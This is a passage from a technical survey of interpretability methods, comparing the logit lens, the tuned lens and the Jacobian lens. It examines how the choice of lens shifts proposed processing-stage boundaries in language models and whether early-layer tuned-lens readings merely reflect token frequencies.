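Regression and KL training produce different levels of confidence. In the example with tokens A and C, regression maps the uncertain state to the average of the two possible final states, (0.2, 0). The final normalization then stretches that short vector to full length, so the lens gives A a probability of 94%, while the model's average is 57%. A is the best available guess, but the lens overstates its probability. Yom Din and colleagues' two measures wouldn't reveal this, because neither depends on the probability that the mapped state assigns. One checks whether the mapped state's top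 token ranks high in the final output, and the other checks how probable that token is in the final output.

A smaller squared error doesn't guarantee better token rankings either. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained translators on squared error and allowed them only to rescale and shift individual coordinates. On four of six models, the right answer appeared among the top ten tokens slightly less often than with the logit lens. The effects were small, and these translators can't rotate states as the full tuned lens can, so the result has little bearing on the full version. But it suggests that moving states closer to their final values, coordinate by coordinate, isn't enough to make them readable.

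### Visual tokens

Tuning helped least on image inputs, which are far from ordinary text. Many systems that answer questions about images cut the picture into patches, turn each patch into a vector and feed these "visual tokens" to a language model alongside the words. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested how often the words decoded by a lens describe what a patch shows. They decoded the patch's state at various layers and gave the top five words to GPT-5, which judged whether any related to that part of the image.

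The LatentLens paper includes tuned lenses trained for four pairings of a language model with an image encoder. Its own method, LatentLens, compares a hidden state with stored states of words from about three million image captions and returns the closest matches, so it doesn't use the output vocabulary.

| Share of patches with a relevant word, average over layers | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
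|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

The tuned lens scored 1.8 percentage points higher than the logit lens on one pair and lower on the other three. With OLMo and CLIP, it scored higher in the early layers but 31 to 44 points lower between layers 24 and 31. Each translator had started as the logit lens, so training removed relevant words that had been visible before.

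A likely explanation is that the translators were trained to reproduce the model's own output. Krojer and colleagues had trained only the component that connects the image encoder to the language model, and only on writing captions. Nothing in that training rewarded a meaningful next-token prediction at the position of a patch, so the output there, even when copied accurately, need not name the object in the picture. The translators were also trained on only 1.15 million tokens, less than a fiftieth of the standard recipe, so undertraining may account for some of the loss.

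## How proposed stage boundaries move when the lens changes

Researchers usually place a stage boundary where a depth profile changes. If the profile comes from a lens, replacing the logit lens with the tuned lens can move the boundary by several layers even though the network stays the same.

### Reading a boundary off a curve

Researchers commonly use three kinds of measure to locate stage boundaries. An onset layer is the first layer at which a lens gives a token or concept at least a chosen probability. Prediction depth is the layer after which the lens's top token no longer changes. It needs no threshold, but a single late switch between two close candidates can move it to the end of the network. The third kind finds the layers between which the entropy of the lens's output distribution, or its KL divergence from the final output, changes fastest.

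Take an invented ten-layer model whose final output gives its preferred token a probability of 0.90. Two lenses read the same hidden states and give that token these probabilities:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens A | 0 | .01 | .01 | .02 | .03 | .05 | .10 | .35 | .70 | .90 |
| Lens B | .05 | .08 | .15 | .28 | .40 | .52 | .61 | .72 | .82 | .90 |

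With a threshold of 0.5, the onset is layer 9 under lens A and layer 6 under lens B, a gap of three layers. The gap is four layers at a threshold of 0.1 (layers 7 and 3) and one layer at 0.8 (layers 10 and 9).

A token with more than half the probability must be the top token, so the prediction depth is no later than layer 9 under lens A and layer 6 under lens B. Either depth may be earlier. For example, lens A gives the token a probability of 0.35 at layer 8, which makes it the top token unless another token has more.

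Lens A's probability rises most between layers 8 and 9, by 0.35. Lens B's rises most between layers 3 and 4, but only by 0.13, and the next two steps are each 0.12. A researcher using lens A would report an abrupt transition near the top of the network, but with lens B would see a steady climb and might not propose a boundary at all.

KL divergence puts the boundaries in different places again. If we treat all the other tokens as a single alternative and leave out lens A's first layer, lens A's divergence falls fastest between layers 7 and 8, from 2.54 to 0.96 bits, and lens B's between layers 2 and 3, from 2.82 to 2.02. The 0 in the table for lens A's first layer stands for some tiny probability. If that probability is one in ten thousand, the divergence drops from 11.5 to 5.5 bits between layers 1 and 2. That is by far the steepest fall, but the lens still gives the token only 1% at layer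 2. The sharp drop after GPT-2's first layer in the 2020 plots was due in large part to the same sensitivity to tiny probabilities.

The entropy depends on how the remaining probability is spread across other tokens, which the table doesn't show. At layer 4, lens A leaves 0.98 for other tokens. If one wrong token has all of it, the entropy is 0.14 bits. If a thousand tokens share it equally, the entropy is 9.9 bits. An entropy curve can therefore fall steeply while the final token's probability stays at 2%.

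Averaging over texts can also hide a boundary. Suppose the probability jumps from 0 to 0.9 at a single layer on every text, but that layer is equally likely to be any of ten layers. The average curve then climbs by 0.09 per layer across those ten layers and shows no abrupt transition.

### The four-stage proposal

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed that language models work in four stages:

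- **Detokenization:** the first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
- **Feature engineering:** the next layers work out what the text is about, with little progress towards the next token.
- **Prediction ensembling:** from about halfway up, many components jointly turn those features into candidate tokens.
- **Residual sharpening:** the last layers clear away leftover features and adjust the model's confidence.

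They studied GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on a million tokens of text. They describe the boundaries as fuzzy and allow the stages to overlap.

Part of Lad and colleagues' evidence doesn't depend on a lens. In four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, they deleted each layer in turn, or swapped it with its neighbour, and compared the final output with the intact model's. Changing the first layer ruined the predictions. Changing a middle layer did far less damage, and swapping did less than deleting. They report that 72% to 95% of predictions survive such changes. Swapping the last two layers ruined Pythia's predictions but left GPT-2's largely intact.

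They also found that early layers direct more of their attention to the previous five tokens than later layers do, as one would expect if early layers assemble words from pieces. The attention step's output is large relative to the feedforward step's in early layers and relatively smaller in later ones.

These results distinguish the first layer from the rest, and in Pythia the last layer too. They provide little evidence about a boundary at the halfway point, because the layers on both sides of it are robust. The declining share of attention is consistent with a change in what the layers do somewhere in the middle, but it can't show where next-token prediction begins.

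Lad and colleagues used the logit lens, whose KL divergence from the final output hardly falls during the proposed feature-engineering stage and starts to drop around the middle of the network. They conclude that the earlier layers produce features without yet turning them into a prediction. But the curve would look the same if those layers already held a prediction in a shifted or rotated form.

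Counts of specialized neurons also depend on the logit lens, so they are not fully separate support for the proposed stage boundaries. "Prediction neurons" are feedforward units that strongly promote a small set of tokens, and "suppression neurons" are units that strongly demote one. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of the depth, after which suppression neurons outnumber them. The team classified each neuron by multiplying its output weights by the unembedding and examining the resulting scores, which amounts to applying the logit lens to weights. If layer 5 uses a different direction for "dog" than the unembedding does, a layer 5 neuron that promotes "dog" could get scattered scores and go uncounted.

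If the residual stream starts to align with the output directions halfway through the model, the KL curve will fall and prediction neurons will appear at that depth, whatever the earlier layers are doing. Lad and colleagues treat this agreement as confirmation, but it adds little because both measures depend on the unembedding matrix. Suppression neurons are less of a problem because they are concentrated in the last few layers, where the residual stream is closest to the format the unembedding matrix was trained on.

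| Boundary between | Evidence without a lens | Evidence that uses the unembedding |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization and feature engineering | Damage from changing the first layer; local attention | None needed |
| Feature engineering and prediction ensembling | Declining share of attention; earlier probing and patching studies | Fall in KL divergence; prediction neurons |
| Prediction ensembling and residual sharpening | Large feedforward outputs; damage from swapping the last two layers (Pythia only) | Suppression neurons; changes in entropy |

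The halfway boundary is therefore the one most likely to move under a different lens.

### Two onsets that came earlier

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* studies a 12-layer model built from units meant to be easy to interpret. Given the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", the model produced "worst". The paper decodes what each attention and feedforward step adds to the residual stream. Through the logit lens, the words involved in getting from "best" to "worst" appear only at layers 9 to 11. Through a tuned lens, they appear six layers earlier, with "worst" among the top five tokens for the feedforward step at layer 3 and "opposite" in first place for the one at layer 5.

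The shift is smaller under a stricter definition of onset. With the tuned lens, "worst" is only fifth on the layer-3 list, is absent from the lists for layers 4 to 8, and ranks first at layer 9. Switching to the tuned lens therefore moves the onset from layer 9 to layer 3 if any appearance in the top five counts, but the onset stays near the top of the network if "worst" must rank first.

Position also affects the comparison, because the logit-lens readings all come from the end of the prompt, whereas each tuned reading comes from the position where the step's output was most relevant to the task. This difference affects the attention step at layer 5, where the tuned readings "ever", "imaginable" and "possible" come from the position of "of". The tuned feedforward readings "worst" and "opposite" come from the end of the prompt, so they can be compared fairly with the logit-lens readings.

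One prompt in one small model can't establish a typical shift. More broadly, the study found that a learned linear lens raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 5–8% to 30–36%. The logit lens clearly misses a lot in those layers, but the accuracy gain doesn't show how many layers a given boundary would move.

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues ran into the same problem with Gemma-2-9B in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026). In their main prompt, item 1 has relation *a* to item 2 and relation *b* to item 3, while item 6 has relation *a* to item 4 and relation *b* to item 7. Item 1 corresponds to item 6, and the model has to find item 7, the counterpart of item 3.

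The squared distances between the hidden states of corresponding items, which can be measured without a lens, shrink in the later layers. The logit-lens probability of the right answer rises at about the same depth, which suggests that the model solves the analogy as it brings these hidden states closer together.

Because the logit lens can underestimate how much information early layers contain, Minegishi and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each layer to pick the right answer to analogy questions. The probe's probability for the right answer typically rose at earlier layers than the logit lens's did. Both readouts improved as the distances shrank, but the layer at which the answer "appears" depends on which readout is used.

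The probe's onset isn't necessarily a more accurate stage boundary than the logit lens's, because the probe, like Billa's on Gemma-2-2B, may have learned part of the task from its labels. Its onset is the layer where a trained linear readout can first find the answer, while the logit lens's onset is the layer where the model's own readout can. Later layers might start using the answer at a different depth from either.

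### Prediction depth and the order of learning

Some claims about depth only compare inputs, such as the claim that a model settles on an answer later for hard examples than for easy ones. These claims still hold under a new lens if it shifts every example by the same number of layers. For example, if prediction depths of 6, 7 and 9 become 2, 3 and 5, the three examples stay in the same order.

Belrose and colleagues tested a claim of this kind on Pythia 12B. For questions from eleven tasks, they compared each example's prediction depth with when in training the model learned it. Predictions for examples that took many training steps to learn tended to settle in later layers. The order of learning is a good outside check because it isn't used to train the translators.

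The tuned lens's depths followed the order of learning more closely than the logit lens's on eight of the eleven tasks, and less closely on the other three. Shifting every example's depth by the same amount would leave the correlations unchanged, so changing the lens must reorder some examples by difficulty.

As a count, eight out of eleven is weak evidence, because a fair coin gives at least eight heads in eleven tosses about 11% of the time. The result favours the tuned lens overall, but the exceptions are a reason not to assume that tuning always improves the ranking of examples.

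### A depth profile that tuning barely changed

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when an open model can help explain a closed one. In one experiment, they gave five open Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models true-or-false questions about short passages. They removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much this changed the gap between the "true" and "false" logits at every layer. They then calculated how well the changes in one model predicted those in another.

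Through the logit lens, the squared correlation between the models stayed at or below about 0.08 for the first 55% of the network's depth, rose sharply between 55% and 70%, and reached about 0.40 at the output. A reader could easily take this rise for a stage boundary.

Chlenski and colleagues repeated the analysis with tuned lenses trained on separate questions from the same dataset. On 100 held-out prompts, the choice of lens did not significantly change the results. They call this check exploratory because they trained each lens only once and sampled only some depths.

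Their measure is also insensitive to several lens faults. An offset that adds the same amount to every logit gap cancels when you subtract one reading from another, apart from its effect on the normalization, and a common scale doesn't affect a correlation. A matrix that rotates the states could still have changed the result, so the experiment is modest evidence that correcting for rotation doesn't shift this profile.

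Even under the logit lens alone, different measures in the same study give very different depths for a boundary. In every model, the KL divergence from the final output fell below 0.1 nats only in the last one to three layers. A boundary defined by that threshold would lie far above the depth where agreement between models rises.

### Readiness for output

The logit lens is the right tool for some questions. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) chose it over the tuned lens because they wanted to know how close each state is to one that the model's own readout can decode into the answer. A tuned lens would show what the state is likely to become after further processing. It would also correct for the state's misalignment with the unembedding, which is part of what one wants to measure when studying readiness for output.

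The plain lens matters for a system that stops a model early and applies the ordinary readout, because such a system can't use an answer that the readout fails to decode. Billa's experiments on Gemma-2-2B also support the plain lens, which was a fairly good guide to where steering would work.

Curth and colleagues used short family stories with statements such as "John has a sister named Elizabeth". Each story ends just before a word like "daughter" or "grandson", which the model can find only by combining two to ten relations. In every pretrained model, the logit lens gives family words a very high probability at some layer about two thirds of the way up or later. This happens earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models.

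The architectures of these models are similar, so Curth and colleagues suspect that differences in training keep some residual streams closer to the output directions than others. If that is right, a late onset in Qwen2.5 needn't mean that the model solves the task late. They also note that the two-thirds figure fits the stages Lad and colleagues proposed. Both groups used the logit lens, so we can't tell from their agreement whether a tuned lens would show the change at the same depth.

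The team fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories in two ways. Making only small adjustments to the attention weights left the onset, the depth at which family words become readable, about where it was before. Changing all the weights made the onset much earlier, especially in the larger models. Models trained either way solved new stories of familiar length, so models with similar success on the task had quite different onsets.

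The team also used causal patching, which doesn't depend on a lens. They changed one relation in a story, restored a single hidden state from the original version, and measured how far the final output moved back towards the original answer. In pretrained models, information about the changed relation generally spread to other positions at earlier layers when the stories were longer. In several of the larger models, the logit lens showed correct answers to longer stories at later layers. These findings are compatible because a model can start combining information earlier on longer stories and still only have the answer ready for output at a later layer.

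The boundary's position also depends on the measure. In almost all the models, the probability of family words dips again in the final layers. On ten-step stories, Phi-4-Reasoning ranks the right word first up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers but only 10% of the time at the end, where a blank line often replaces it. Curth and colleagues suspect that the prompt format was wrong for the model. When the top token changes like this, the onset of the answer is well before the last layer, but the prediction depth is close to it.

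### Two accounts of how models use depth

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* places a change near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, and most of its evidence needs no lens. The study measures how much each layer changes the stream relative to the stream's length:

$$\frac{\|h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell\|}{\|h_\ell\|}.$$

This ratio drops sharply around the middle of the network and grows again only in the last few layers. At about the same depth as the drop, the cosine similarity between a layer's update and the residual stream changes from negative to positive. Most layers before that point partly cancel what is already in the stream, while later ones reinforce it.

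The team also skipped individual layers at earlier positions in a text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer from the second half had almost no effect, except for some layers at the very top. As a check, the team used the logit lens, and its readings began to approach the final output at the same depth.

Using a tuned lens wouldn't change the update sizes, the cosine similarities or the skipping results. The finding that something changes in the middle of this model therefore looks secure, although the main results come from only ten maths problems. The study's interpretation, that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token, is less secure. The skipping results support it, because layers that don't affect later positions can matter only for the current one. But they don't show that prediction begins in the second half, and a tuned lens might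 reveal much of the prediction in earlier layers.

Lombardo and colleagues used the tuned lens to find the boundaries by comparing the directions in which neighbouring translators make their strongest corrections. The similarity between neighbours rises with depth, levels off and then falls. They place one boundary where it levels off and another where it starts to fall. On average, the three resulting phases cover 20%, 59% and 21% of the depth.

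In their interpretation, the model first stores several candidate tokens at once, then raises one above the others, and finally writes the winner in the form that the unembedding reads. The two lenses give very different pictures of this process:

| How often the lens ranks the model's final token first | First phase | Middle phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned lens | rises from 20% to 35% | rises to about 56% | continues to rise |
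| Logit lens | about 1% | 3–10% | 30–50% |

A researcher using only the logit lens would see one change, about four fifths of the way through the layers. The tuned lens's accuracy rises smoothly through all three phases, so a researcher who looked only at its predictions might see no boundary. This difference resembles the one between lenses A and B, but it occurs in real models.

The three phases depend on the shape of the translators' matrices and on the rule for finding bends in the curve. The rule selects one bend in each half of the curve, so it always returns two boundaries. Changing the number of directions kept per matrix moved the boundaries only slightly, with a standard deviation of at most 3.9% of the depth. But that check reuses the same trained matrices. Pettyjohn and colleagues found that very different matrices can translate almost equally well, so retraining the lens with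 other settings would be a stricter test.

Measurements of the hidden states give the phases some independent support. The number of dimensions the states effectively occupy increases during the first phase and peaks near its end. The layers' updates grow up to tenfold in the last phase. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and they did not intervene on the models to test what each phase does.

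| Account | Models | Lens | Main boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi | Logit lens, with deletion and swapping | After the first layers, about halfway, and near the end |
| *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* | Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 | Logit lens as a check | About halfway |
| Curth and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 | Logit lens, with patching | Answers readable from about two thirds |
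| Lombardo and colleagues | Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 | Tuned lens | About 20% and 79% |

The accounts are also based on different models and measures, so the lens can't be the only reason their boundaries differ. The same applies to a guess-then-refine account from the tuned lens and to three regions found with the Jacobian lens.

Giving stage boundaries as percentages of depth can also mislead. Lombardo and colleagues found that the last phase takes up a nearly constant number of layers while the middle phase grows with the model. A last phase of seven layers would be 25% of a 28-layer network but only 11% of a 64-layer one.

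*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* fitted linear maps from the layers of a shallow Qwen model to those of a deeper one and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. This suggests that all stages of processing lengthen in proportion as a model gets deeper, whereas Lombardo and colleagues' phases imply that mainly the middle lengthens. The maps don't use a vocabulary readout, so they could help settle the question without a lens, provided they are precise enough near the first and last layers to show whether the stages there take up a fixed number of layers or a fixed share of the network.

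## Whether the tuned lens reads early states or supplies token frequencies

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that the tuned lens's readings of the first few layers are mostly very common words. They concluded that models first guess from word frequency and then refine the guess as they take in context. Measurements on Claude Sonnet 4.5 raise the possibility that the common words come from the lens's learned offset rather than the model's early layers.

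### Common words in the first layers

The guess-then-refine study by Gupta and colleagues covers GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using the translators that Belrose and colleagues released. Gupta's team sorted each model's vocabulary by frequency in English Wikipedia, where the ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text. They then cut Wikipedia passages off at random points and recorded the lens's top token at every layer.

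At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final output. Tokens outside the thousand most common ranked first for only about 10% of passages in the early layers, and roughly four times as often in the final output. When the first layer's top token was one of the ten most common, the final output had a different top token about 80% of the time. The other models showed similar patterns.

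With the logit lens, by contrast, the top tokens at early layers mostly fall outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues treat this as a decoding failure, because these rarer tokens make up nearly the whole vocabulary. A token drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would be one of them 98% of the time.

They argue that an early layer has gathered too little context to do better than corpus statistics, and that pretraining naturally favours relying on those statistics. But the pretraining loss scores only the final output, so it doesn't directly reward an early layer for encoding a prediction that a lens can decode. The tuned lens's loss scores the lens's output at every layer, so it rewards the lens for producing a sensible prediction whether or not the state contains one.

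### The learned offset in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the residual-stream directions that raise each token's score under the two lenses. The logit lens takes each direction from the unembedding alone, while the tuned lens also transforms it with the translator's matrix. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the two lenses' directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the matrix was close to the identity.

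The two lenses still gave very different readings in these layers. When the researchers removed the tuned lens's offset, the KL divergence between the readings fell to nearly zero. They concluded that the tuned lens's advantage there comes from the offset alone and that the lens "is ignoring the input".

If the same is true of the models in the guess-then-refine study, an early reading of "the" comes from an offset that researchers fitted separately from the model, not from a guess the model has made by that layer. This is an inference, because the two studies have no model in common.

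### Why a constant lowers the loss

A lens can lower its loss a great deal without using the state at all. Let $p(\cdot \mid x)$ be the model's final output on context $x$ and $\bar p$ the average of these outputs over all contexts. A readout that ignores its input gives the same distribution $q$ every time, and its average KL divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\bar p)\big]}_{\text{mutual information}} + \underbrace{D_{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)}_{\text{token bias}} .$$

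This follows from writing $\log (p/q)$ as $\log (p/\bar p) + \log (\bar p/q)$. The second logarithm doesn't depend on the context, so averaging over contexts replaces its weight $p$ with $\bar p$.

The mutual information measures how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the token the model will predict. It equals the entropy of the average output distribution minus the average entropy of the individual output distributions. It does not depend on $q$. The token bias disappears when $q$ equals $\bar p$.

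For example, suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) in 70% of contexts and (0.1, 0.9) in the other 30%. A fixed readout of (0.1, 0.9) has a loss of 1.76 nats in the first group and zero in the second, an average of 1.23 nats. The model's average output is (0.66, 0.34). Token bias accounts for 0.91 nats of the loss and mutual information for the remaining 0.32. Changing the fixed readout to (0.66, 0.34) removes the 0.91 nats, about three quarters of the loss, without using any information about the context.

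A translator can produce a nearly constant readout if its offset has a much larger norm than the states. That readout can match the average output as closely as any single vector can after the final normalization. The token bias that the offset must correct can be large, as in GPT-Neo-2.7B, where it is 4 to 5 bits.

The best constant also ranks the same token first in every context. In the example, this is the first token, which the model ranks highest in only 70% of contexts. Counts of top tokens therefore exaggerate how strongly a lens favours common words. A lens can give "the" exactly the right average probability and still show it as the top token at many positions, because no other token has a higher average.

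Even an untrained lens can supply token frequencies. GPT-2's final LayerNorm adds a constant vector, which the unembedding turns into a fixed score for each token. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, these scores correlated at 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. Removing them worsened the logit lens's median rank for the model's top token at layer 0 from 43 to 910.

### Two checks of the guess-then-refine result

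Gupta and colleagues knew that the tuned lens might be responsible for the common words, so they ran two checks. In one, they compared each token's average probability under each lens with its average in the final output. In Pythia 6.9B, the tuned lens's averages matched the final ones, while the logit lens greatly underestimated the probability of common tokens in the early layers. They took this as evidence that the tuned lens adds no extra probability to common tokens.

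This test measures token bias, so it can't distinguish a lens that reads the state from one that ignores it. The best constant readout ignores the state but would pass perfectly, since it equals the average output by definition.

The other check was whether the lens's training produced the effect. Common tokens have more influence on the KL loss, so the translators might have learned to handle only those tokens well. Gupta and colleagues trained new lenses and cut the loss contribution of "the", which makes up 4–5% of the text, by a factor of 1,000. In Pythia 6.9B, "the" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers. They concluded that the early states themselves are biased toward it.

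How much this shows depends on how they reduced the contribution of "the", and their description fits two procedures. They may have scaled down the term for "the" in the KL sum at every position. If each token $v$ has weight $w_v$ and the model gives it probability $p_v$, the loss is lowest when the lens's probabilities are proportional to $w_v\,p_v$. A fully trained lens would then rank "the" first only where the model gives it a thousand times the probability of any other token. If "the" stays prominent under this loss, information in the state can't explain it. More likely, training stopped too early, or the unembedding directions of common tokens are so similar that raising "of" and "and" also raises "the".

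Alternatively, they may have dropped most positions where the next token was "the". The lens would still learn the frequency of "the" from the remaining positions, because its targets are full probability distributions. If the model gives "the" a probability of 0.6 at 5% of positions and 0.02 everywhere else, the average is 0.049. Dropping those 5% of positions lowers the average to 0.02, which could still be among the highest in the vocabulary, so the check is weak evidence under either procedure.

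Gupta and colleagues also point out that they trained every layer's translator with the same loss, yet common tokens dominate only in early layers. But a lens trained to match the output predicts average token frequencies wherever it can decode little else. We would see the same pattern whether early layers lack the information or hold it in a form that an affine map can't decode.

The same doubt applies to the finding that models settle on function words at earlier layers than content words. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so at about layer 20. A lens that shows "the" by default will match the model's final prediction from the first layer whenever that prediction is "the", so this default could produce part of the difference.

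Other results in the study are harder to explain this way, because a constant can't supply the right token for a particular name. When Pythia 6.9B recalled facts with three-token answers, the first token emerged at around layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12.

Gupta and colleagues also ran an experiment without a lens. They copied the state from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question at the same layer. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D when they copied the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later one. This is good evidence that the model commits to a set of possible answers partway through its layers, but the experiment doesn't test whether it makes an early guess based on token frequency.

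### Whether the lens ignores the state

The measurements on Sonnet 4.5 don't quite establish that the lens's output is independent of its input. The translator adds its offset to the state, so the state still reaches the readout. If the offset is much longer than the state, the result is almost constant. But an offset can also cancel a constant that obscured useful evidence, as in the earlier displacement example, where adding (0, 3) restored both correct predictions.

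The translator's matrix could also move information to where the unembedding can use it. Suppose a three-coordinate state is (10, 0, 1) when the model will predict A and (10, 0, −1) when it will predict B. After an RMSNorm with unit gains, the second coordinate is A's logit, and its negative is B's. Only the third coordinate distinguishes the two states, and the unembedding doesn't use it. A translator adds half of the third coordinate to the second and removes the large constant in the first with an offset of (−10, 0, 0).

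| Readout of the A state | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.50 |
| Matrix and offset | 0.82 |
| Matrix without the offset | 0.54 |
| Offset without the matrix | 0.50 |

The tuned direction for A has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the logit-lens direction, and removing the offset brings the two lenses' readings within 0.004 nats of each other. Both results resemble those for Sonnet 4.5, but in this example the matrix makes the tuned lens informative. Once the offset is gone, the large constant nearly hides the matrix's effect. The example shows only that the matrix could play the same role in Sonnet 4.5 and that removing the offset can't rule this out. Keeping the offset and replacing the matrix with the identity would be a more direct test.

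Results from other models suggest that their early readings do depend on the state. A constant readout would always give the same top token, but Pythia 6.9B's early readings included rare tokens for about a tenth of passages. About 20% of the common tokens read at the first layer also matched the final output. A fixed guess would match that often only if one token made up a fifth of the model's final predictions, which is unlikely when the ten most common tokens together make up a third.

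*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports how often each lens's top token was correct in a 12-layer model, over 204,800 tokens:

| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| After the first layer | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| After the fourth layer | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Final output | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Always guessing "the" would be right about 4–5% of the time on ordinary English text. After the first layer, the tuned lens does about twice as well, so it must be using information in the state. That information could be just the current token, since "the" is a better guess when the current word is "of".

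The translator's accuracy at the embedding is only 3.5%, no better than a constant guess. This is odd, because the embedding identifies the current token, and a well-trained translator should be able to learn which tokens tend to follow it, much as Elhage and colleagues' model with no layers does. The result suggests that this translator was far from the best possible one.

### Whether training keeps the matrix near the identity

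Belrose and colleagues start each translator at the identity and train it for 250 steps with weight decay. If the Anthropic researchers trained theirs similarly, the matrix could have stayed near the identity because training hardly changed it, rather than because the early states contain nothing more to read.

The two-token example shows how this could happen. Suppose one coordinate of the state perfectly separates the contexts where the model favours the first token, where it is 0.1, from the others, where it is −0.1. The lens initially gives the first token a probability of 0.1 and can adjust that token's logit through an offset or a weight on this coordinate. The average error driving the offset is initially 0.56, because the correct average probability is 0.66.

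Once the offset has corrected the average, the gradient on the weight is only 0.034, and changing the weight moves the logit only a tenth as far as changing the offset by the same amount. With equal step sizes, progress through the weight is therefore about 170 times slower than initial progress through the offset. A short run could learn the offset but leave the weight almost unchanged, missing the remaining 0.32 nats, all of which this coordinate could supply.

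This depends on the size of the coordinate. If its values were 10 and −10, training would change the weight faster than the offset. The explanation is plausible for early layers because their states often have small norms, but it needs testing on real models.

Weight decay could add to the effect, but only if the software makes it pull the matrix towards the identity rather than towards zero.

The regression maps of Yom Din and colleagues avoid most of these problems, because least squares has an exact solution that doesn't depend on a starting point or a number of steps. In the 48-layer GPT-2, the top token from their mapped states matched the final top token at least 28% of the time. A constant prediction is unlikely to match that often, so GPT-2's early states probably contain evidence that a linear map can use. Their maps have no offset, but a matrix can still produce a nearly constant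 shift when all states share a large common component. The size of a lens's offset therefore doesn't reliably measure how much the lens depends on its input.

### Controls that would settle the question

Shuffling the inputs is the most direct test of an existing lens and needs no retraining. At each position, researchers would give the lens a state from a random position in another text, taken from the same layer, and compare the reading with the model's output at the original position. A readout that ignores the state would score the same as before. In the two-token example, the results would be:

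| Readout | KL on the right states (nats) | KL on shuffled states (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (0.1, 0.9) | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Constant (0.66, 0.34) | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Lens that reads the state perfectly | 0 | 0.74 |

Researchers could also swap states only between positions with the same current token. If the lens's score fell after ordinary shuffling but not after this restricted shuffling, the lens would be using the current token but not the wider context.

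An offset-only lens, which Belrose and colleagues define as a step towards the full tuned lens, would show what the matrix contributes. The test should compare its loss with the losses of the full lens and the constant $\bar p$. The constant requires no training, and its loss equals the mutual information. If the offset-only lens matches the full lens and both do better than the constant, the lens is reading the state but the matrix isn't helping. If neither does better than the constant, the lens has learned no more than token frequencies.

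Neither control can show whether a better-trained lens would extract more information about the next token from those layers. Testing this would require training the translators for much longer, from several starting points and without weight decay. If the loss kept falling and the matrices moved away from the identity, the result on Sonnet 4.5 would be partly due to how the translators were trained. If longer training changed nothing, that would be much stronger evidence that an affine map can't extract more.

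In *What do your logits know?*, researchers asked three vision-language models whether a given object was in a picture and recorded the tuned lens's scores for the answer tokens across the layers. From these scores, simple classifiers recovered much about the picture, including properties the question hadn't mentioned. A fixed offset can't carry information about a particular picture, so the readings must depend on the model's state in at least some layers. Repeating the analysis with scores from only the first third of the layers would show whether the early readings do too.

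## The Jacobian lens and the recovery of intermediate concepts (2026)

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it can show the answer at layers where the model is still computing intermediate steps, and hide the concepts involved in them. This is the opposite of the logit lens's late-layer bias, which tends to make concepts appear too late.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, already gave this as their reason for avoiding the tuned lens. They wanted to know whether Llama-2 passes through English when it answers in another language. When a prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur", the logit lens shows the English "flower" at intermediate layers and the Chinese word only near the end. A tuned lens is trained to predict the final output from intermediate layers, so its training would "optimize away" the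 English stage they were looking for.

Keeping the logit lens meant accepting its late-layer bias. On the translation prompts, neither the English nor the Chinese word gets any noticeable probability in the first half of Llama-2's layers. The entropy there is about 14 bits, close to the maximum of 15 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Those layers may not represent the concept of a flower yet, or they may represent it in a form the unembedding can't decode.

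### From a small change to a lens

The Jacobian lens is meant to correct for drift without learning the model's answers. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

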